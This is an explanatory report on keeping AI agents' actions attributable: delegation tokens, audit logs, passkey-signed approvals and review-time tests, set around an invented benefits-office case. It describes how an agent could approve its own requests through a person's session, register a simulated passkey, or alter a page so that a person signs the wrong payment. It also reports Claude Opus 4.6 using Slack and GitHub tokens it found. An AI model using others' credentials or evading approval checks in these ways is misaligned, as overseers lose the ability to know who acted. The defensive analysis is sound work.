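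The most important assumption here is this: "An approval such a writer records for a signed-in account is its holder's." That assumes away Reyes's problem. Like the case system, an authorization server identifies an approver by a session or another credential, which an agent may also be able to use.

Without this assumption, all three logs in State B could agree even though no person had approved anything. If the agent could operate Alvarez's browser while Alvarez was signed in to the authorization server, it could request a grant and then approve the request itself. The server would record an approval from Alvarez's account at 10:02:11, and the gateway would record the delivery four seconds later.

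The same records would then fit two histories, one in which Alvarez approved the email and one in which the agent did. By the paper's argument, the claim that a person approved it is undecidable. Adding a fourth or fifth log wouldn't help if each took Alvarez's name from the same session, because the logs would have different writers but share one piece of evidence about who was acting. Telling the two histories apart would require at least one independent record that depends on something Alvarez could do and the agent could not.

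State C doesn't depend on the assumption. If a complete grant log contains no approval from any account, neither a person nor an agent approved the email through the server. Independent logs can therefore show that a required approval is missing, even when they can't show that the person named in a recorded approval gave it.

*Auditable Claims* acknowledges part of this limitation, which is that no record can show what an approver understood or intended. But it treats the approver's identity as known. Its method is sound for an office whose agents can't reach people's credentials, but the ways agents commonly get access make that condition hard to meet.

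### The privacy cost of fuller logs

A second record of an agent's actions also duplicates the data the agent reads. The ledger that Dai and colleagues used stores every request to the model, and at the benefits office those requests could contain applicants' incomes, medical letters and bank details. The ledger needs to be about 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, but theirs was 2.78 times as large because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the ledger kept each version.

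Microsoft records details about Copilot's activity in its general audit log but has chosen to leave out the text of prompts and responses, according to *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a guide from Splunk, which sells log-analysis software. The guide says this is partly because prompts may contain confidential information that every administrator with access to the log could read. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could read it too. But if Reyes disputed an approval, a log without prompts could not show what instruction the agent had received.

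Detailed records can also be used in lawsuits. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot opened certain files for a user, the other side could demand those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly while searching for an answer.

*Auditable Claims* recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on who can read them and for how long. For an approval, these might be the time, case number, account, token ID and client ID. The second writer could store a fingerprint of the applicant's letter instead of the letter itself. If a dispute arose, the office would produce the letter, and anyone could check that its fingerprint matched.

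A plain fingerprint doesn't always hide the data behind it. Someone who knows that an entry must be either "approved" or "refused" can hash both words and see which one matches. The office can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it and keeping that value secret until an auditor needs it.

Fingerprints also make it easier to delete personal data from a log that is supposed to be permanent. Removing an applicant's letter from the chain would break it, but if the chain contains only the letter's fingerprint, the office can delete the letter and its random value when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. After that, nobody can use the log to check what the letter contained, so the office has to keep the letter for at least as long as someone might dispute the decision.

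## How can credentials keep the agent distinct from the person?

The office has to give the agent a credential in the agent's own name, and the case system has to accept that credential and record the name in its log. If the agent acts with Reyes's credential instead, the agent's name won't be in the log, however well the log is protected.

### Two tokens for the same approval

Many access tokens are short documents made up of named fields and signed by an authorization server. Anyone who holds a token can decode and read its fields, and the signature lets the receiving system detect any change. The table shows two invented tokens that a casework assistant could use to approve case 4471.

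| Field | What it means | Impersonation token | Delegation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| iss | The server that issued the token | benefits-login | benefits-login |
| sub | The person whose authority the request uses | dreyes | dreyes |
| act | The party acting for that person | (absent) | {"sub": "case-assistant"} |
| aud | The system the token is for | case-system | case-system |
| scope | What the holder may do | cases:approve | cases:approve |
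| exp | When the token expires | 12:20 | 12:20 |

The case system would approve the case with either token. The tokens differ only in the "act" (actor) field, which comes from OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard. With the delegation token, the case system can log "case-assistant, acting for dreyes". South argues that such tokens should replace impersonation.

Developers don't all put the agent's name in the same field. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, puts the agent in the client ID field and the person in "sub". A case system that checks only "act" would miss an agent named in the client ID field.

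A client ID may also reveal little about the program using it. Some connectors let any program register itself and receive an ID, and South warns that this creates anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organisation. The log might then show that "client-7f3a" acted for Reyes, but nobody could tell what client-7f3a was. One proposed remedy is for each program to publish a description of itself at a web address and use that address as its client ID.

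An "act" field is good evidence that software sent the request on Reyes's behalf. A missing field is much weaker evidence that Reyes sent it, because an agent that controls Reyes's browser or finds an old token on a disk also leaves no "act" field. The office can treat a missing field as a sign of a person only if its agents cannot obtain credentials that name a person and no agent.

### The exchange, step by step

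Suppose Reyes signs in to the assistant and asks it to deal with case 4471.

1. The assistant's server receives a token that names Reyes and works only with the assistant.
2. The server sends this to the authorization server as the "subject token", together with an "actor token" that names case-assistant. It asks for a token that the case system will accept.
3. The authorization server verifies both tokens and checks whether case-assistant may act for dreyes. The subject token can include a field that lists who may.
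4. The authorization server issues a new token with dreyes in "sub" and case-assistant in "act".
5. The assistant's server sends the approval with the new token, and the case system verifies the signature and logs both names.

The standard makes the actor token optional. If the assistant's developer leaves it out, the authorization server may return a token that names only Reyes. That token still works, so no error would alert the developer that the assistant's name is missing.

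The model takes no part in these steps. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model have no access to the agent's credentials or to any others needed for its tools, so that a hidden instruction in a letter can't make the model use or reveal them.

That rule would have prevented the incident in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a Slack token it found on the computer where it was running. But an agent that can run commands on a developer's machine can usually read the same files as the developer. To follow the rule, the developer would have to move the tokens out of those files, for example into a separate program that adds them to outgoing requests. That program would need its own rules about which requests to allow.

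### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose case-assistant passes the case to another agent, letter-checker, which reads the applicant's letters and sends the approval itself. A further exchange produces a token with one actor inside another:

```
"sub": "dreyes",
"act": {
  "sub": "letter-checker",
  "act": { "sub": "case-assistant" }
}
```

The outer actor is the most recent, so this token means that letter-checker sent the request after case-assistant, acting for Reyes, gave it the task. Under RFC 8693, the receiving system considers only the person and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the request. Earlier actors are listed only for information. A system that logs only what it needed for that decision would therefore record letter-checker but omit case-assistant, which may have chosen the case.

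South wants the last system in a chain to be able to verify every step back to the user. A nested token alone doesn't allow this, because the case system checks only the signature of the server that issued the final token and relies on that server for the earlier steps. This is reasonable if one authorization server handled every exchange, but less so if letter-checker belongs to a contractor with its own. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing tokens were designed for a single trust domain and a few handoffs, and don't adequately express or verify authority that agents keep passing on.

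Each handoff should also narrow what the next agent may do. If letter-checker only needs to read letters, case-assistant should pass on only permission to read, not permission to approve. With Token Exchange, the authorization server issues every narrower token, so it can log each handoff and cancel the permission later. However, each exchange adds delay. If each took 50 milliseconds, getting a separate token for each of the 212 approvals would add about 11 seconds to a six-minute run.

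Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder make a narrower copy without contacting the server. This is faster, but South describes cancelling such copies as a largely unsolved problem, since the holder may already have passed them further along the chain. An office that needs to establish afterwards which agent acted should probably accept the delay of contacting the authorization server, because the server keeps a log of exchanges that the agents don't write.

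Forks are harder to tell apart. If a copy of case-assistant uses the original's credentials, the "act" field will contain the original's name. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier for each agent, but they define an agent as a workload (a running piece of software), so several forks inside one program could count as one agent.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a scheme for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never reuses, and signs a statement that the agent presents to the authorization server. The server needs to establish trust only once, with the platform. This could make it easy to give each fork its own identifier, provided that the platform treats forks as separate agents. The scheme depends on the platform identifying its own agents correctly, and Carleton works for Anthropic,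 which runs such a platform.

### Where the agent's name gets lost

A delegation token is useful only in systems that support it. If the next system accepts only user tokens, a connector may exchange the delegation token for an ordinary key or session in Reyes's name, and every log from that point on will identify only Reyes.

Some connectors also forward the token they received instead of exchanging it for their own. Kasselman and colleagues advise against this because it makes tokens easier to steal. Forwarding also makes the record less accurate, since the token identifies the agent as the sender when the connector sent the request.

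The agent's name can be missing from the log even when the case system accepts the delegation token. Software written for human users may look up the account in "sub", copy it into the "user" field and ignore "act". The log would then read "user dreyes approved case 4471 at 12:14:07", just as it would with an impersonation token.

The office can test whether the agent's actions are recorded under its own name without special tools. Someone asks the agent to approve a made-up case, then looks for the agent's name in the log of every system that handled the request. They should also check the reports that managers read, because a report can leave out a column that the log contains.

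Agents that operate a web page may never use a delegation token. South points out that they bypass the authorization controls built for programs and act as the person in front of the screen. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would have the company that runs an agent sign each of the agent's web requests, so that a site could recognise them. This works only for companies that choose to sign. The signature also identifies only the platform that sent the request, and doesn't show whether Reyes gave the agent permission to approve anything.

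### What the standards bodies propose

Most of the necessary technology already exists, and Kasselman and colleagues, who work for OpenAI, AWS, Okta and three other companies, define no new protocol. They arrange existing standards into what they call an agent identity management system. Its layers build on one another:

- Every agent has a unique identifier.
- A credential ties that identifier to a cryptographic key.
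- A provisioning service issues the credential after checking the agent's software and surroundings.
- The agent uses the credential to prove its identity, and an authorization server decides what it may do.
- Monitoring records the result and can lead to the agent losing access.

Agents need separate identifiers before monitoring begins, because if two agents share one, the logs can't show which of them approved case 4471. The draft also rejects fixed keys as a way to identify agents, partly because they are bearer credentials that don't identify their user.

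The draft lists the minimum that an audit record must contain. The example shows what the case system might have recorded for case 4471.

| Required content | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | case-assistant |
| Person or system that delegated authority, if any | dreyes |
| Resource or tool | Case 4471 in the case system |
| Action requested and authorization decision | Approve; allowed |
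| Time and correlation ID | 12:14:07; r-88213 |
| Any security assessment that influenced the decision | Software check passed at 12:09 |
| Any later revocation or remedy, and its cause | None |

With this record, an investigator would have known immediately that an agent sent the approval, without comparing sign-ins, locked screens and gateway traffic. The record still wouldn't show who had judged the applicant's case, because the "authorization decision" in the list is only the server's decision to allow the request. The list also has no field for the model's version. The security assessment could include the version, but the draft doesn't require it, so the March and August entries could look the same despite a change of model between them.

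The IETF draft *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026) points out that this list doesn't specify the format of the record, and proposes one called a permit, which is signed evidence of an authorization decision. In another draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that existing audit systems often capture isolated events, and that auditors need records linking the user's intent, the delegation, the authorization and the action. Intent will probably be the hardest of these to record, because even an exact copy of an instruction such as "clear the simple ones" may not show whether Reyes meant case 4471.

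None of these drafts is a finished standard. The IETF's working group on identity for software workloads adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and by September 9, 2026 had replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means only that the group has agreed to work on the text, so the requirements may change. An office buying software now could still use the seven items as a checklist. The original draft gives no evidence from organisations that have implemented the whole system, and several of its authors' employers sell identity products, so it is better evidence that the design is coherent than that it works at scale.

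NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project, mostly as questions. They ask how to link an agent's identity with a person's when a human must approve its actions, and how to ensure non-repudiation for agents' actions and trace them back to human authorization. NIST's existing non-repudiation control doesn't separate a person from a process acting for them, so an answer could matter a great deal to someone in Reyes's position.

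The proposed project would cover agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources. NIST took public comments until April 2, 2026, and said they would help determine whether it builds a demonstration. The project is meant to produce a practice guide based on a working example with commercial products. Such a guide could show whether products from different companies keep the agent's name all the way to the final log, which the drafts do not show.

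### Which controls address which route

Delegation tokens keep the agent's name from being dropped during token exchange. Other causes of misleading records need other controls, each of which has drawbacks.

| Control | What it mainly prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for each agent | Agents inheriting a person's session | Someone has to create, manage and eventually delete every account |
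| Consent from each user of a connector | Colleagues' requests running under the maker's name | Each user has to sign in, which unattended agents can't do |
| Permissions that are narrow and expire | Old permissions outlasting the task | People have to renew permissions more often |
| Tokens bound to a key | Use of a copied token | Every program has to protect and replace its keys |
| No approval by whoever made the request | One party completing a decision alone | A second person's time |
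| Signed model and adapter versions | A new model inheriting trust in the old one | Staff have to test and approve each change |

**Separate accounts.** Starting an agent through a Linux server's service manager keeps Reyes's login ID out of the audit records. If the agent also has its own account, the records will show the agent's user ID. South recommends managing agents' accounts with the tools organisations use to add and remove employees. Deleting the account matters as much as creating it, because if the agent loses only its current tokens, it may still be registered and able to obtain new ones.

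A separate account also suits an agent that works overnight. The agent can obtain a token on its own behalf, and the log will then list no person, which is accurate if nobody requested the action. If someone did request it, a delegation token is better because the log should list that person as well as the agent.

If the connector behind the 212 approvals had required each user's consent, it would have needed a token for the colleague who uploaded the cases. The log would then have recorded that colleague and case-assistant, not Reyes.

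Keeping the agent distinct from the person is harder when several people direct one agent in a shared chat. An ordinary delegation token has one subject, and South reports that no popular protocol supports agents that serve a group whose members have different permissions. The most accurate choice there is probably to give the agent its own account, as Anthropic did for Claude in Slack channels, and to keep a separate record of the discussion.

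**Narrow permissions that expire.** Short-lived tokens, often recommended for agents, wouldn't have prevented the 212 approvals by themselves. The connector was using a new token issued under a five-month-old permission. To prevent this, the office has to make the permission itself expire, for example 30 days after Reyes grants it.

Narrowing the grant would have helped more. If it had let the agent sort cases but not approve them, the case system would have refused all 212 requests. South also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. A limit of 50 would have stopped the run after about a minute and a half, well before case 4471.

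Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for calls between the internal parts of a service. Each token covers a single transaction and its details, so a token for approving case 4471 could not be used for case 4472 or for a larger payment on the same case.

All these limits lead to more requests for permission, which people may start to approve reflexively. The office should therefore reserve the strictest limits for actions that matter, such as approvals, and let permission to read or sort cases last longer.

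DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) binds a token to a cryptographic key. A program creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For every request, the program uses the private key to sign a short proof that includes the type of request, the destination address and the time. Someone who copies the token but not the private key can't produce a valid proof.

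South mentions DPoP as part of a security profile for high-risk transactions such as bank transfers. It also seems reasonable for case approvals that lead to payments. Another option is to tie the key to the encrypted connection, but Kasselman and colleagues note that proxies and gateways often end one connection and start another, which breaks the link. Signing each request, as DPoP does, avoids that problem.

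Key binding doesn't help if the agent can use the key. An agent on Reyes's laptop might request a signed proof from the same software Reyes uses, and the proof would be valid. Storing the key in a security chip prevents the agent from copying it, but not necessarily from requesting signatures. A stronger arrangement gives the agent and Reyes's browser different keys and logs the key's fingerprint with each action. The log would then show which of them acted, even if both tokens named only Reyes.

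**Separating requesters from approvers.** Many organisations already forbid people to approve their own requests, but a system that only compares account names can miss self-approval when agents are involved. If case-assistant requests a payment on Reyes's instructions and Reyes approves it, the account names differ although Reyes is behind both actions. The same happens if one of Reyes's agents requests the payment and another approves it.

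The system should therefore compare the people behind the accounts. If the request names dreyes in "sub", neither Reyes nor any agent acting for Reyes should be able to approve it. GitHub launched its coding agent in 2025 with a similar rule that the developer who asked the agent for a pull request could not approve it.

A rule requiring independent review works only if the system can identify who made the request. When Opus 4.6 used somebody else's GitHub token for a pull request, the user who had asked for the change could have looked like an independent reviewer. Misattribution can therefore let a bad decision get past review, as well as confuse a later investigation.

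The rule also can't ensure that the second person thinks about the request. A colleague who approves everything adds a name to the record but little scrutiny. The approval step would have to provide any stronger proof that a particular person was present, such as an approval signed with a passkey.

**Signed model versions.** To detect a replaced model, the software that runs the model can compute separate fingerprints of the base model's weights, any fine-tuned adapter, and the agent's standing instructions, then sign them and add them to the record of each run. If the fingerprints from August differ from those of the version Reyes tested in March, an investigator knows that something changed, even though the agent's name stayed the same.

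The office could also prevent the action. Kasselman and colleagues would let checks on an agent's software influence whether it receives a credential, and South describes identity tokens that include the agent's model, provider and version. An authorization server could therefore stop case-assistant from approving cases until someone had tested the new version.

The signature is only as reliable as the party that computed the fingerprints. If a developer types in a version number, as happens with some rented models, the signature proves only that the developer typed that number. A customer who rents a model can't examine its weights, so the provider would have to sign a statement naming the version that produced each response. Fingerprints can also cause needless work, because converting the weights to a more compact format changes the fingerprint even if the agent's decisions stay almost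 the same. The office would still have to test the agent or accept the change untested.

### Older systems that accept only human accounts

The main objection to all this is that an older case system may be unable to read a delegation token. It may require every user to have a staff number, a role and a password, and its log may have room for only one name. Replacing such a system could take years, and the office may want to use agents now.

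The office could give the agent an ordinary account with an obvious name, such as "agent-cases-01", and record who is responsible for it. This requires no new software, and nobody reading the log would mistake the agent for Reyes. However, the office may need an extra licence, and the log still won't show who asked for each action. If the system or the law requires the approver to be a named official, the agent should only prepare cases and a caseworker should approve them.

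If the case system accepts only the accounts of existing staff, the office can place a gateway in front of it. South describes a gateway that exchanges a modern token for the simpler credential an older system expects. The assistant would send the gateway a delegation token naming dreyes and case-assistant. The gateway would check the token, record both names with the time and case number, and sign in to the case system as dreyes.

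This is a partial remedy because the case system's log would still name only Reyes. Anyone investigating case 4471 has to know that the gateway's log exists and find the matching entry there. If the case system has a notes or reference field, the gateway can write its correlation ID in it, so that the case system's entry points to the gateway's log. Otherwise, the investigator has to match the two entries by case number and time.

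The gateway's log is also incomplete if agents can bypass the gateway. An agent in Reyes's browser could reach the case system directly, and a missing gateway entry would then wrongly suggest that Reyes had acted in person. To prevent this, the administrator could make the case system accept connections only from the gateway and require people to sign in there with a key that agents can't use. This would be inconvenient for staff, but without it the administrator can use the log to confirm that an agent acted but not that a person did.

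A gateway that can sign in as any caseworker is a serious risk, because an attacker who took it over could approve cases under any caseworker's name. The office should limit the gateway to the accounts and actions that agents need, and have someone other than the gateway's administrator keep a copy of its log.

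## When does a recorded approval show that the person decided?

Suppose the benefits office now gives its agent a separate account and requires a caseworker to approve every payment. The entry for case 4471 would read "requested by case-assistant, approved by dreyes". The agent no longer appears under Reyes's name, but "approved by dreyes" is still ambiguous. It could mean that someone clicked a button in the agent's chat window, that the authorization server issued a grant, or that Reyes's phone signed the payment. Most readers will assume that Reyes looked at the case and decided that the applicant should get the money, but none of these events shows that she did.

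| Evidence of approval | Who produces it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The agent's own interface | The interface registered a click or a reply | Whether the authorization server allowed the action |
| Grant | The authorization server | The server allowed the action after an approval from Reyes's account | Who was operating the account |
| Signature | Reyes's own device | Someone used the device to approve this exact action | What that person saw, read and understood |

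No system directly records whether a decision was informed, so this must be inferred from evidence such as what was on the screen, how long Reyes had to read it, and whether Reyes ever refuses anything. Even a careful decision may leave little trace. If Reyes reads the whole file on paper and then types "go ahead" in the chat, the only record is a confirmation.

### Why a confirmation needs a grant

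The harness draws the button, receives the click and writes the history, so a confirmation is only as reliable as the harness. Under Section 10.7 of the IETF's *AI-Auth* (Kasselman and colleagues, July 2026 draft), confirmations that an agent's software collects during a task "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The software must tie each one to a verifiable grant from the authorization server, and the agent must not treat a click in its own interface as sufficient. The working group's later version keeps this wording. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* relies on it in finding that an email with a confirmation but no grant broke the firm's policy.

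The draft suggests using the CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication) protocol to turn a confirmation into a grant. The agent asks the authorization server for permission, and the server sends a notification to Reyes's phone and issues the token if Reyes approves it there. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the device where someone uses a service from the device where they sign in and consent. This separation helps because an agent that controls Reyes's laptop can't normally press a button on Reyes's phone, and it never handles Reyes's credentials.

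CIBA works less well when the need for approval arises halfway through a task, according to both the draft and the working group's June minutes (IETF, 2026). For example, an agent might start by reading letters and only later find that it has to make a payment. *JWT Authorization Grant Interaction Response* (Parecki, Campbell and Liu, 2026) proposes a way for an authorization server to signal that it needs the user before it can continue, but it is an early individual draft. Until the standards cover such cases, some developers will probably use an approval button in the chat window instead.

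A grant can also be too broad to show that a person approved a particular payment. Reyes's "cases:approve" permission from March is genuine, but a developer could pair it with any click in August and claim to have followed the draft. To show that Reyes approved this payment, the grant has to name the payee and the amount. *Auditable Claims* points out that the draft's minimum audit record includes the action but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing who received an approved payment.

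Even a precise authorization grant doesn't show who gave it, since an agent may be able to use the person's session with the authorization server. A signature from a device that the agent can't operate is stronger evidence that the person approved the action.

### How a passkey signs one payment

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a device creates for one website. The website keeps the public key, and the private key stays on a phone, laptop or security key, though some passkeys sync between a person's devices. People mostly use passkeys to sign in. The website sends a random number called a challenge. The device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

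If Reyes signed in this way at 8:41 on Monday, the signature covers only Monday's random number, so it proves nothing about a payment on Tuesday. Replacing passwords with passkeys gives the office better evidence of who signed in, but not of who approved anything afterwards.

To get a signature for a particular payment, the payment system can use a fingerprint of that payment as the challenge. Suppose the agent has prepared this one, where the last item is a random value that the system uses only once:

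```
pay $1,840.00; case 4471; account 2208; request 91f0
```

1. The payment system computes the fingerprint of this text, say 6ad3, and sends it to Reyes's browser as the challenge.
2. The browser adds the address of the website it is connected to. Reyes can't alter this address, so a fake website can't trick Reyes into producing a signature that the real one would accept.
3. Reyes touches the device, which sets the user-presence flag. If the device also checks a PIN, fingerprint or face, it sets the user-verification flag.
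4. The device signs the challenge, the address, the flags and a counter together.
5. The payment system checks the signature, the address and the flags. It then computes the fingerprint of the payment it is about to make and compares it with the signed challenge.

Now suppose that someone changes the payee's account from 2208 to 9934 after Reyes has signed. The fingerprints in the table are again invented.

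| What arrives at the payment system | Fingerprint of the payment | Challenge in the signed data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original payment | 6ad3 | 6ad3 | The system pays account 2208 |
| A new payee, with the signed data unchanged | f07e | 6ad3 | The fingerprints differ, so the system refuses |
| A new payee, with the challenge changed to match | f07e | f07e | The signature fails, because Reyes's device signed 6ad3 |

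In the second row, Reyes's signature is genuine but belongs to a different payment. In the third, the attacker has made the fingerprints match, which makes the signature invalid. The attacker can't pass both checks without a new signature from Reyes's device.

This protection works only if the payment system computes the fingerprint itself. If it accepts a fingerprint from the agent, the agent can send 6ad3 with the payment to account 9934. The system must also reject a request value it has already accepted, or someone could use one signature to pay account 2208 twice.

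A program using a key-bound token also signs each request, but it does so without anyone touching a device. The two flags are therefore an important part of the evidence for an approval. The office should keep the payment text, the signed data and the public key so that someone else can repeat the checks years later. If it kept only a log field that reads "passkey: yes", a reviewer would have to trust that the payment system had recorded it correctly.

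### What a valid signature leaves open

The user-verification flag means that the device accepted a PIN, a fingerprint or a face, though a colleague who knows Reyes's PIN could also set it. The user-presence flag means only that someone touched the device, so the office should require both flags for an approval.

Software can also imitate the device. Tools for testing websites include simulated authenticators that set both flags with no person involved. An agent with access to Reyes's open session might register a simulated passkey on the account and then approve payments with it. The office can guard against this by registering each caseworker's device in person, or by accepting only hardware that its manufacturer vouches for.

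The problem is harder when Reyes does touch the device, but after seeing the wrong information. A passkey prompt typically names the website and the user account but not the payment, so Reyes has to rely on the page behind the prompt. An agent that controls the browser could request a payment to account 9934 and alter the page to show account 2208. Reyes would touch the device, the signature would cover f07e, and every check in the table would succeed, because the fingerprint only protects the payment from changes made after Reyes signs.

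Reyes is safer approving on a phone that the agent can't reach, as long as the server writes the summary from the same data it fingerprints. The server can also include the summary's text in the fingerprint, so an investigator can later establish what the server sent to the phone. But an accurate summary can still mislead. "Pay $1,840.00 for case 4471" leaves out that the applicant's account number changed yesterday.

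### The Agent Authenticator design

*Agent Authenticator*, a paper dated November 2026, proposes a way to separate standing permission from approval of a particular action. A program called the authenticator runs apart from the agent and holds the agent's keys, in secure hardware where possible. The agent can request a signature but never handles a key.

Reyes would first sign a mandate that lists the agent's key, the services it may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval each time, and an expiry date. Reyes would sign it with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's cryptographic hash as the challenge, so existing devices would work unmodified. The paper recommends a passkey that can't leave its device.

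For each later request, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record of the action. This record contains the service's address, a fresh challenge, the mandate's fingerprint and two flags. The "mb" flag means the agent is acting within its mandate. The "ha" flag means a human approved this specific action, and a record with this flag must include a passkey signature over the record's fingerprint. The service verifies that signature before it accepts the request.

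The 212 approvals would have gone differently under each kind of mandate:

- If the March mandate had covered only sorting, the authenticator would have refused all 212.
- If it had allowed approvals without further consent, they would have gone through with "mb" set and "ha" unset. The log would show that Reyes had permitted approvals in general and had not approved these cases.
- If it had required fresh consent, Reyes's phone would have received 212 requests over lunch.

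The second outcome is especially useful because "approved by dreyes" can't record it. However, the "ha" flag is only a report from the authenticator. If the case system stored the flag but discarded the passkey signature, an investigator would have to rely on that report as evidence of the approval.

This design is unproven. The paper reports no full implementation and no measurements of speed, usability or deployment. Its security analysis is informal, and someone with administrator access to the computer could defeat the check on which program is requesting a signature.

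The paper also estimates how the design would have fared in five real incidents. One involves the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole publishing tokens and inserted itself into software packages its victims maintained. The paper rates this attack as "blocked", partly because a person would have to approve every publication. The approval step helps only if the maintainer refuses an unexpected request, and the paper acknowledges that user studies are needed to find out whether people review such requests carefully.

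### Doctors' approvals at Cigna

Some evidence suggests that people approve decisions in bulk when a computer has already sorted them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* cites ProPublica's report that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) places this period in 2022 and alleges that doctors rejected claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening patients' files.

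According to the plaintiffs, Cigna's PxDx system picked out treatments that didn't match preset criteria. The case didn't involve generative AI, but it is relevant because a doctor's approval was supposed to represent a medical judgement. That approval could mislead without anyone misusing a credential. Passkeys would not have helped, since doctors could have validly signed each batch.

The 1.2 seconds is an average, so it doesn't show how long doctors spent on any particular claim. The average would be the same if they had spent 24 seconds on one claim in 20 and no time on the rest. But at that average, 300,000 claims take only 100 hours in total, so the doctors can't have read much.

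*AI lawsuits spread to health* (Axios, 2023) reports another allegation, that a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. Someone who worked 176 hours that month and did nothing else could have spent at most about 10.6 seconds on each. ProPublica and the plaintiffs' law firm concluded from internal documents that a person could work that fast only by confirming the algorithm's decisions in bulk. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much medical judgement went into the criteria beforehand.

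Axios also reports that about 80% of the denials customers appealed were overturned. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so we can't conclude that 80% of all denials were wrong.

In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits rested on a misunderstanding. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports that the court rejected part of that motion on March 31, 2025. According to Courthouse News, the judge let some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether treatment was necessary. The ruling did not decide whether those claims were true.

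Cigna contests the reported figure of 1.2 seconds, and no court has yet examined the evidence. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the proposed schedule, the plaintiffs would have until October 29 to ask the court to certify a class. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

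### What acceptance rates can show

Software that asks people for permission can easily count how often they agree. A very high acceptance rate doesn't prove that nobody reads the requests, because most of the requests may be reasonable.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which a careful person would refuse 30.

| How the person handles requests | Acceptance rate | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
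| Reads every request and makes no mistakes | 97% | 30 of 30 |
| Reads nothing and refuses 3% at random | 97% | About 1 of 30 |
| Reads nothing and accepts everything | 100% | 0 of 30 |

The first two people have the same acceptance rate, although one is an excellent reviewer and the other is useless. The rate also depends on the agent. If a better model makes five bad requests in 1,000, a perfect reviewer's acceptance rate rises to 99.5%. A rising rate could therefore mean either that the agent has improved or that its users have stopped paying attention.

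The office needs to know how often Reyes refuses bad requests. It could plant some, as it can in the weekly lists of decisions, by occasionally sending Reyes a payment request that names the wrong payee, with the payment system set never to pay it. If Reyes approves 12 of 20 such tests, Reyes's other approvals are weak evidence of review. If Reyes refuses all 20, the result is encouraging, but Reyes could still be missing up to about 14% of bad requests. The tests also measure only the kind of error the office thought to plant.

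### A review-time test

Planted requests measure a person's habits. To judge a single approval, an investigator can compare the time the person had with the time needed to read the request. If the request contains *w* words, and the office assumes that nobody reads more than *r* words per second, reading it takes at least *w* / *r* seconds. A person who approved it sooner can't have read the whole request in that time.

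The office should set *r* high so that the test rarely flags a fast reader by mistake. If *r* is 10 words per second and the summary of case 4471 has 300 words, Reyes would need at least 30 seconds to read it. If the summary appeared at 12:14:03 and the approval arrived at 12:14:07, Reyes had time to read at most 40 words. At the same speed, 1.2 seconds is enough to read 12 words.

For a group of cases, the investigator adds up all the time the person had the files open. A person who reads at most *r* words per second can read at most *rT* words in *T* seconds, or *rT* / *w* cases of *w* words each. If Reyes had the 212 cases open for 20 minutes in total, that is enough time to read 12,000 words at 10 words per second, or 40 cases of 300 words each, so at least 172 cases were not read in full. If the cases differ in length, the investigator should count the shortest first to find the largest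 number Reyes could have read.

This is fairer than the pace test because it counts any reading Reyes did before pressing "approve all". The office therefore has to log when each file was open as well as when the approval arrived. Those times should come from the server that sends the text, because the agent's interface could record a false display time.

Someone who did the work can still fail the test. Reyes may have read the letters on paper, discussed the case with a colleague, or needed only one line of the summary to decide. A failed test is a good reason to ask Reyes what happened, but it isn't enough to show that Reyes was careless.

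The timing test misses more uninformed approvals than it catches, because people can have enough time to read without using it. Reyes could leave the page open while making coffee, or read every word of a misleading summary. Staff who know the threshold can wait that long before approving. If the office disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds to encourage reading, every approval will pass and the test will be useless. A pass is therefore only weak evidence of an informed decision.

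### Approving every action or a defined batch

Reading 212 summaries at 30 seconds each would take Reyes 106 minutes. If Reyes has only an hour, approving each case separately leaves 17 seconds per summary, which is too short even for a fast reader. The log would contain 212 individual approvals, many of them made with little review.

Reyes could instead approve the cases as one batch and spend the hour on 30 of them, at two minutes each. If the agent has decided ten of the 212 wrongly, a random selection of 30 has about a 79% chance of including at least one. Finding one would give Reyes a reason to stop the whole batch. If the agent has made only one mistake, the chance falls to 14%. Batch approval would therefore probably catch an error the agent keeps making but miss a single bad payment.

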